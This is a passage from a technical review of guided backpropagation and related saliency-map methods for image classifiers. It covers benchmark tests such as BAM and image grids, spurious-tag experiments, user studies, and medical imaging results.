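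Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each network needed for its task.

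| Accuracy | Object in scene | Object on grey | Scene alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy. The scene network did slightly better without the objects, so a good map should give a pasted dog much less weight for this network than for the object network.

Yang and Kim also varied the importance of the dog in smaller steps by training ten scene networks. For the first, dogs appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, which made them a useful clue. For the tenth, dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, so they gave no information. Removing the dog from bamboo forests lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% in the first network, but only from 95% to 93% in the tenth. Grad-CAM's score for the dog closely followed this decline in importance. The guided backpropagation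 map hardly changed, and the dog's edges remained visible for all ten networks.

This seems to conflict with Yona and Greenfeld's experiment, in which guided backpropagation highlighted an espresso and left out the irrelevant baboon beside it, perhaps because the baboon had its own half of the image, while the dog stands in front of the scene. Layers that respond to bamboo stems may also respond to the outline of a dog that interrupts them. Neither paper tested this explanation.

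In a third experiment, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the logits were almost the same with and without it. In over 80% of the images, most of the methods still gave the area much more weight once the dog was there. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM clearly highlighted the dog. However, an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network didn't use the dog. If the eyes raised a logit by 3 and the ears lowered it by 3, the total would stay the same, and a map that marked both would be correct. The ten scene networks are better evidence, because the dog's usefulness changed from one network to the next while the map stayed nearly the same.

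BAM tests only whether a map highlights things that matter less, so it can detect false edges but not missed surfaces. Yang and Kim also didn't include occlusion or any other perturbation method for images.

### Grids of photographs

Yang and Kim could show only that a dog mattered less to one network than to another. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, made it impossible for some pixels to matter at all. They arranged ImageNet photographs in grids of two by two, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph, they calculated

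score = positive values inside that photograph's cell / positive values in the whole grid

If the positive values in the four cells total 40, 25, 20 and 15, the first cell's score is 0.40. A map that spreads its values evenly scores 0.25.

In the ordinary version of this test, the network processes the whole grid at once. A dog in one corner can raise the logit for another breed in the opposite corner, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct. In the stricter version, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final layers, so the other three photographs can't affect its logits. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to see whether a method would highlight a photograph of that class even when it had no influence on the logit.

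| | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, at the pixels | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers than at the pixels | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |
| Grad-CAM, at the last convolutional layer | Good | Highlights both copies of the class |

Guided backpropagation was bound to do well on the disconnected grid. Its signal travels back along the network's connections, and none of them lead from the logit to the other cells. The backward ReLU can remove a signal but can't create one where there is no connection. The method would score perfectly even on a network with random weights, so the result is weak evidence that the map reflects what the network learned. The test is more useful for Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the whole grid, so it can't separate the two copies.

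The ordinary grid is more like the photograph of the cat and the boxer, because every cell contains strong evidence for some class. At the input pixels, all the backpropagation methods tested, including guided backpropagation, placed positive values almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it. This result is expected for guided backpropagation, given its low class sensitivity.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same pattern for disconnected grids on VGG19, a deeper network. The backpropagation methods located the correct cell perfectly, and occlusion almost perfectly. Occlusion does slightly worse because a square on the border between two cells covers pixels from both, so both get credit for the drop in the network's output.

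In 2025, Anani and colleagues ran the ordinary grid test, again counting only top-ranked pixels that were stable under noise. On ResNet-18, guided backpropagation scored lowest of the five backpropagation methods when they were applied at the input pixels. When the test was limited to the top 10% of pixels, almost all of the counted pixels from occlusion, RISE and LRP lay in the correct cell. Guided backpropagation scored much better on some larger networks, such as ResNet-152, but again had hardly any stable pixels.

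RISE did much better here than in the 2022 test by Rao and colleagues, probably because they counted all positive values, including those RISE gives to pixels with no effect. Counting only the highest-ranked pixels excludes most of these values.

Neither kind of grid measures whether a map is accurate within the correct cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A thin outline of a dog and a solid patch over its fur can get the same score, regardless of whether the network used the outline or the fur. The grids can therefore show that a map highlights edges in the wrong photograph, but not that it highlights irrelevant edges or misses relevant surfaces in the right one.

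### Backgrounds and hospital tags

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave a network a misleading clue and checked whether the maps revealed it. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network reached 97% accuracy on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use them.

Each map was compared with an ideal mask that covered the background and left out the animal. The structural similarity (SSIM) between map and mask was 0.58 for guided backpropagation, 0.62 for the gradient map, and, for two perturbation methods, 0.59 for LIME and 0.58 for KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values). On this measure, guided backpropagation did about as well as the two perturbation methods.

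A second standard weighted the mask by the map the method produced for the background alone. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, LIME 0.88 and KernelSHAP 0.78. But an edge detector would probably score well too, because it outlines the bamboo the same way with or without a dog in front, except where the dog covers it. The experiment had no comparison network that relied on the animals, so it can't show whether the maps depended on the network or only on the picture.

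Another experiment in the same paper suggests that guided backpropagation maps depend largely on the image. The researchers compared maps of Fashion MNIST images from a network trained on clothing with maps from one trained only on handwritten digits. The rank correlation was 0.51 for guided backpropagation, the highest of the 15 methods, and about 0 for LIME and the gradient map. They also trained a network with 10% of the labels reversed. For every method, the map of a mislabelled training image was similar to the one from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99.

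Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) include the missing comparison network in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training images of the pre-puberty stage. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other images changed the prediction to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time. For the comparison network, the figure had to be below 10%. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and dog breeds.

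The table gives the SSIM between each map and a mask that marks only the tag. The other methods are the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag: guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Network relies on the tag: other methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Network doesn't rely on the tag: guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
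| Network doesn't rely on the tag: other methods | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 |

Guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting the tag when the network relied on it, but the worst at leaving it out when the network did not rely on it. A tag is made of sharp letters on a plain background, so a method that draws edges will usually find it. Guided backpropagation maps also tend to be less noisy, which raises their structural similarity (SSIM) to a mask that is mostly blank.

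The table also contains some evidence in favour of guided backpropagation. Its map matched the tag more closely when the network relied on the tag than when it did not, by 0.20 on hand X-rays, 0.13 on knee X-rays and 0.07 on dog breeds. The differences for the gradient map were 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05. So guided backpropagation did reflect the network's reliance on the tag to some extent, and by this rough comparison more than the gradient map did. But someone inspecting a single network has no second network to compare it with, so they can't tell from a clearly outlined tag whether the network relies on it.

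The maps were even less useful when the images contained no tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such images, as an engineer who didn't know about the tag might do. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network and the sound one produced rather similar maps, with SSIM scores of 0.75, 0.66 and 0.64 on the three tasks. The other methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, but these lower scores don't mean that those methods revealed the fault, because noise alone lowers SSIM.

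The same study gave 200 people a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). It used SmoothGrad for the attribution maps and didn't include guided backpropagation. For a network that relied on a misleading signal, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation, whether or not participants had been warned that such signals might be present. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful without leading them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and had used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names. In the 2020 paper, a study of 54 people found that they relied mainly on the predicted labels, even when they had maps.

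Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to rely on a blurred background, but none of the four attribution methods reliably revealed this. The clue is a lack of sharp detail, which guided backpropagation's contours are poorly suited to showing. But the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients failed too, so the backward ReLU can't be the only reason. The study didn't include occlusion, which would depend heavily on the fill value here because blurring an area that is already blurred changes almost nothing.

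### A network that judges brightness

A more direct test for missed surfaces needs a task in which the surface determines the answer. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, generated images of a single grey circle on black, with small squares of random brightness scattered over them. The circle's grey level alone determined the class. On a scale from 0 to 255, circles with grey levels between 0 and 30, between 120 and 150, or between 210 and 240 belonged to one class. A circle at 40 belonged to another, so separating dark circles from light ones wasn't enough to classify them. The larger of their two networks reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for always choosing the most common class.

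They first tried ordinary guided backpropagation, then changed the calculation to show that the network also used pixels far from the edges. The ordinary map measures what happens when one pixel gets brighter. The new version adds a pattern to a whole patch:

score = derivative of f(I + α × p) with respect to α

In this formula, f is the network's output, I is the image, p is the pattern at a chosen place and zero everywhere else, and α is the pattern's strength. The patterns come from principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among patches in the training images. As in guided backpropagation, the calculation leaves out negative contributions during the backward pass. Each chosen place gets its highest score across several patterns and patch sizes, and interpolation fills in the rest of the map.

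For the true derivative, a patch's score is the sum of its pixel derivatives, each multiplied by the pattern's value at that pixel. The same is true of guided backpropagation if it removes negative values only at the ReLUs. When the pattern is uniform, faint values of the same sign therefore add up across many pixels.

Suppose the ordinary map is 0.1 at every pixel inside the circle and has a line of −1s beside a line of +1s along the circle's contour. Patterns normally have length 1, so a uniform square pattern k pixels wide is 1/k at each of its k² pixels. Inside the circle, it scores k² × 0.1 × 1/k = 0.1k. At a straight piece of contour, a pattern that is negative on one side and positive on the other scores 2, whatever its width.

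| Patch width | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the circle | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| At the contour | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the ordinary map, the contour is ten times as strong as the interior, but with patches 30 pixels wide, the interior is stronger. A nearly black area in a guided backpropagation map is therefore not evidence that the network did not use that area, because the whole surface may have a large effect even when each pixel has a small one.

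Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy show examples in which the new map correctly fills the circle and the ordinary map doesn't. They chose these examples from "many test images" and didn't score the maps. Because the background is black, the step in brightness at the contour equals the circle's grey level, so a network could solve the task from the contour alone. When the researchers shuffled the pixels so that no circle remained, the larger network still learned to reach 97.6%. This shows that a network can do the task without contours, but not that the network trained on intact circles did so.

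The new map also needs a randomization test. Guided backpropagation on a network with random weights reproduces the picture, including its surfaces, so a filled circle might appear without any training. A more direct check would be to change the grey level only in the middle of the circle and record the logits, although this would add a new edge. The case is good evidence that the ordinary map can fail to show a surface, but weaker evidence that the new map shows what this network used.

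### Photographs without a known answer

Guerzhoy had earlier been more positive about guided backpropagation. In *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023, first presented at a conference in 2017), Joshi and Guerzhoy adapted VGG-16 to detect whether a photograph is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network was right for 92.5% of the photographs they had collected from Flickr. They used guided backpropagation to explain individual answers. In one correctly oriented photograph, the map showed the outline of a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph that the network took to be upright, it showed a wine glass, and they suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture. Other maps showed birds and people.

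These explanations are plausible, because the shape of a lamp or a bird is a good clue to which way is up. A method that draws outlines is also less likely to miss the evidence here than in the task with grey circles. But nobody knew in advance which objects the network used, and Joshi and Guerzhoy call their interpretations "necessarily speculative". They started from a VGG-16 trained to recognise objects, so its convolutional layers probably already responded to birds and glasses. Guided backpropagation could therefore have drawn these objects even if the final layers ignored them.

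Yang and Kim consider their artificial test easier than real images. They argue that a method that fails it will probably fail on real images too, but that passing it doesn't guarantee success on them. This is reasonable, but artificial images aren't easier in every way. Cut-out dogs and printed tags have unusually crisp borders, which may make guided backpropagation draw more false edges than it would in an ordinary photograph. A grid of four photographs is also unlike anything in the network's training. But a network trained to depend on one tag is simpler to explain than one that combines many weak clues, some of which can replace each other.

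The results still give a reason to doubt the explanation of the wine glass, since guided backpropagation drew the dog in BAM even for networks that made little use of it. A direct test would be to cover the glass, using more than one fill value, and check whether the predicted orientation changes.

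## What people can do with the maps, and their record in medical imaging

Joshi and Guerzhoy saw a wine glass in a map and inferred why their network had misjudged a photograph. Many people read attribution maps this way, without covering the object to check. A map could still be useful if it helped them predict what a network will do or notice when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by giving people tasks with known answers.

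### Predicting what the network gets right

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed maps from guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or LIME, all for the same ResNet-50, to 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw only one kind of map. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with their maps. They then estimated how often the network classified photographs of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more it would get right.

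| | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions for single photographs | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 0.127 | 0.901 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 0.069 | 0.850 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 0.128 | 0.874 |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods. For single photographs, Grad-CAM's advantage over guided backpropagation was too small to rule out chance. Part of the advantage may come from the display, because Grad-CAM's colours lay over the photograph, while the guided backpropagation map appeared separately below it.

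None of the maps helped much in absolute terms. Someone who ignores the maps and always answers "correct" is a better baseline than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If that also held for the photographs in the study, this person would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped at all.

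Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that it may suit audits where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The suggestion seems weak because the measures cover only the 36 photographs whose maps participants saw, and guided backpropagation came last on the insertion test. A good deletion score can also come from damaging the image, and it doesn't make up for the method's failures in randomization tests.

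### Studies of other maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 2021). Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw a visual explanation. One group's heat map came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The study did not include guided backpropagation. The researchers had tried the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a Shapley-value method) in a pilot study, but dropped them because they found them too noisy to be useful.

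| Explanation shown | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object finder unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The researchers had altered a third of these photographs to fool the network. On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation than with no explanation.

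The results were better for unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur. A simple rule that accepted or rejected labels by the network's confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence but no map reached 84.8%, and the best group with heat maps reached 88.8%. But the object finder's maps also clearly improved on the simple rule. A heat map can therefore help someone check a label by drawing attention to the object, even if it contains no information about the network. A guided backpropagation map might help in this way too, but that would not be evidence that it is faithful to the network.

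*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios. Kares and colleagues note that Grad-CAM, for example, helped people predict one classifier's answers but not those of the other two. They describe their own study as the first of this kind to include guided backpropagation, so the work by Colin and colleagues is only indirect evidence about that method.

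*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a smaller experiment using pictures with captions printed on them. The researchers had estimated whether the picture or the caption mattered more to each network. Fifty people looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and judged which mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

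In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped participants identify some of the features to which the network was sensitive, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found no convincing evidence that maps help people with simple image classification. It describes them as more valuable for detecting bias, although they sometimes misled people there too. SmoothGrad maps also helped only partially in the dog-breed study with misleading signals.

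Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments on the maps and the scores used to evaluate them, without measuring how people perform. They argue that existing scores don't allow a fair comparison, and that maps contain too little information about the network's accuracy, the relationship between classes, or the effect of changing an image. This supports doubts about saliency maps in general, but it isn't evidence that guided backpropagation misleads people more than other methods do.

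### Why an outline persuades

Sharp outlines encourage the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. A viewer who recognises a dog's ears and muzzle supplies their own explanation of the network's decision, but the map does not show whether the network used the ears to recognise a dog, to rule out a cat or not at all.

Even a correct map of locations would leave this gap. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably find it convincing, because the lines belong to a husky. The flute map would present the same lines as the explanation for an absurd answer. Guided backpropagation is especially prone to this problem because its maps hardly change with the class.

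People may also look at the same map with different questions. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture could explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". They class guided backpropagation as a method that explains one class without comparing it with another. If the map shows fur, a viewer who wants to know how the network told two breeds apart may take the fur as the answer.

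*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) asked people whether a map aligned with an object in an image, and found that the map's visual design affected their judgement. The same attribution values can therefore seem more or less convincing depending on how they are displayed.

It is less clear that sharp outlines persuade people more than broad patches do. Kares and colleagues expected participants to prefer guided backpropagation because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. But they found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction between the three methods. Average satisfaction was about 3.9 out of 5 in every group, although participants mispredicted more than a third of the photographs. People can evidently be satisfied with a map that helps them little, whether it shows contours or patches.

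### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Researchers have applied both kinds of map to medical images, where a convincing but wrong explanation could affect a patient's care. *Testing the Robustness of Attribution Methods for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Eitel and Ritter, 2019), a study of brain scans, compares guided backpropagation, occlusion, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation. Eitel and Ritter repeatedly trained the same network, with identical settings, to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then compared each test subject's maps across the trained networks. Some widely used methods gave highly inconsistent maps, and comparing the maps by eye was not enough to reveal this.

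Maps that change whenever someone retrains the network can be correct, though a doctor would reasonably distrust them. Suppose one network relies on the left hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and another relies on the right. Faithful maps of the two should differ, even if the networks are equally accurate. A method that copies the outlines of the brain would give consistent maps however much the networks differed. Consistency across retrained networks is therefore useful evidence only for a method that has also passed a randomization test.

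Alzheimer's disease destroys brain tissue, and the fluid that replaces it is dark on the usual type of structural scan. Occluding healthy tissue with a black patch could therefore make it look diseased and raise the disease score instead of lowering it.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods, including guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps located the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomized, stayed similar when the same network was retrained, and stayed similar across different architectures. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

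The researchers measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map marks most of the diseased area and little else. A perfect score is 1. The comparison networks had been trained specifically to locate disease.

| | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate the disease | Methods that failed weight randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 | 5 of 8 |
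| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 | 2 of 8 |

Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease. But poor localization alone doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. A classifier may recognize a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score badly on localization. The randomization failures are stronger evidence against the methods, because they don't depend on where the disease is.

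The technology news site The Decoder reported on another medical benchmark, which found saliency maps less reliable than people had assumed. It compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion but not guided backpropagation, with radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. All seven were less accurate than the radiologists. Such comparisons test the maps but not the doctors who would use them. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, who studied 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays with AI assistance, note that researchers seldom evaluate explanations with the people meant to use them.

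### Disease without an outline

Pneumonia and fluid in the lungs often appear as a gradual change in brightness over a large area. The one-filter network from the section on edges can illustrate how this affects a map of contours. The filter is still (−1, 0, +1), but the signal now rises gradually instead of in one step.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
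| Signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forward mask | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Map | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Every unit along the slope is active, so their contributions cancel in the middle and the map marks only the two ends. A wider slope would leave a wider blank area. In a real X-ray, noise and the edges of the ribs could easily hide the faint marks at the ends. A trained network has many more filters, some of which respond to surfaces, so its map need not be completely blank. But as with the network that judged grey circles, faint responses at individual pixels can add up to a large effect that is hard to see in the map.

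Occlusion can measure the effect of a whole area if the patch is large enough, but the patch's fill value can also affect the result. Healthy lung is dark on an X-ray because it contains air, while fluid makes it lighter. A black patch over fluid may therefore look like healthy lung, and a grey patch over healthy lung may look like fluid. Repeating the test with several patch sizes and fill values would show whether the result depends on these choices.

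Stefani and colleagues, who tested newer methods, suggest that radiologists may find broad maps more natural for diffuse disease. For a patient with heart failure, the maps from a convolutional network covered the whole area of the heart and lungs, while those from two other types of network marked small spots. The broad maps probably are easier to interpret, but part of their breadth comes from enlarging a 14 by 14 grid, so it isn't evidence that the network used the whole area.

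### Comparing maps with where people look

Stefani and colleagues compared maps with recordings of human gaze for three types of network: a convolutional ResNet-50, a transformer, and Vision Mamba, which reads the patches of an image as a sequence and updates an internal state as it goes. None of the networks saw the gaze data during training. The recordings came from 25 non-experts viewing birds, 20 people viewing faces, and one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays.

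For birds, the correlation between map and gaze was 0.74 for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, 0.60 for the transformer and 0.13 for Mamba. Transformers and Mamba need different explanation methods, so the study changed the method along with the network, and the differences could come from either.

The chest X-ray results show more clearly why agreement with gaze is a poor measure of a network's reasoning. In the table, overlap is Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when the map and the gaze recording have identical distributions. The transformer and Mamba each have their own version of LRP.

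| | Classification accuracy | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Transformer, LRP | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Transformer with most layers frozen, LRP | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Mamba, LRP | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

The first three rows describe the same network and the same X-rays, so the differences between them come entirely from the explanation method. The least accurate network had the highest overlap with the radiologist's gaze, and the most accurate had the lowest.

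Stefani and colleagues interpret Mamba's high overlap and near-zero correlation as a sign that its map highlights the right region but with the wrong intensities. Two nearly flat maps would give the same pattern. Suppose gaze is spread over four areas as 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the map has 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.99 and the correlation is 0, although the map gives almost no information about where the radiologist looked.

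Even a perfect match with gaze recordings would not establish that a map is faithful, because the recordings contain no information about the network. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map should highlight the tag and therefore agree poorly with the gaze of a radiologist who ignores it. Disagreement can also be reasonable. In the face images, people looked mostly at the nose and eyes, while the ResNet-50 maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The viewers had no task, but the network had to recognise emotions, for which the mouth is a sensible clue.

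Stefani and colleagues say they don't consider a network better merely because it resembles human behaviour. They did not test guided backpropagation, so their results don't update the 2016 finding that it matched human attention better than occlusion did.

### Networks without ReLUs

Many current image networks, including most transformers, use smooth activations instead of ReLUs. A common one is GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a random value from a standard bell curve falls below that input. It behaves like a ReLU for large inputs, but it outputs small negative values for negative inputs. Its slope is positive at −0.5 and slightly negative at −1, so units don't divide cleanly into on and off.

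Guided backpropagation is defined only at ReLUs, and there are several ways to extend it to GELUs, which give different results. One could apply the ReLU rule as if each GELU were a ReLU. One could also keep GELU's true slope and remove negative gradients either before or after multiplying by it.

| | y = −1, R = 10 | y = −0.5, R = 10 | y = 1, R = 10 | y = −1, R = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.8 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
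| Treat GELU as a ReLU | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Remove negatives before multiplying | −0.8 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Remove negatives after multiplying | 0 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 |

Anyone who reports a guided backpropagation map for such a network therefore needs to state which rule they used. Changing the activation is also unlikely to fix the method's main weakness, which is that its maps tend to copy the photograph. In the one-layer random network that Nie and colleagues analysed, GELU's slope is on average larger for filters that match the image patch. If one removes negative gradients before multiplying by this slope, the average signal still points towards the patch.

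Software may not warn the user when guided backpropagation has no effect. According to the documentation of Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, its guided backpropagation overrides the gradients of ReLU functions, and each ReLU has to be a separate module because the library can't override one that the code calls as a plain function. A network that has only GELUs gives the library nothing to override, so the result is the ordinary gradient map. An easy check is to compute both maps for the same image and see whether they are identical.
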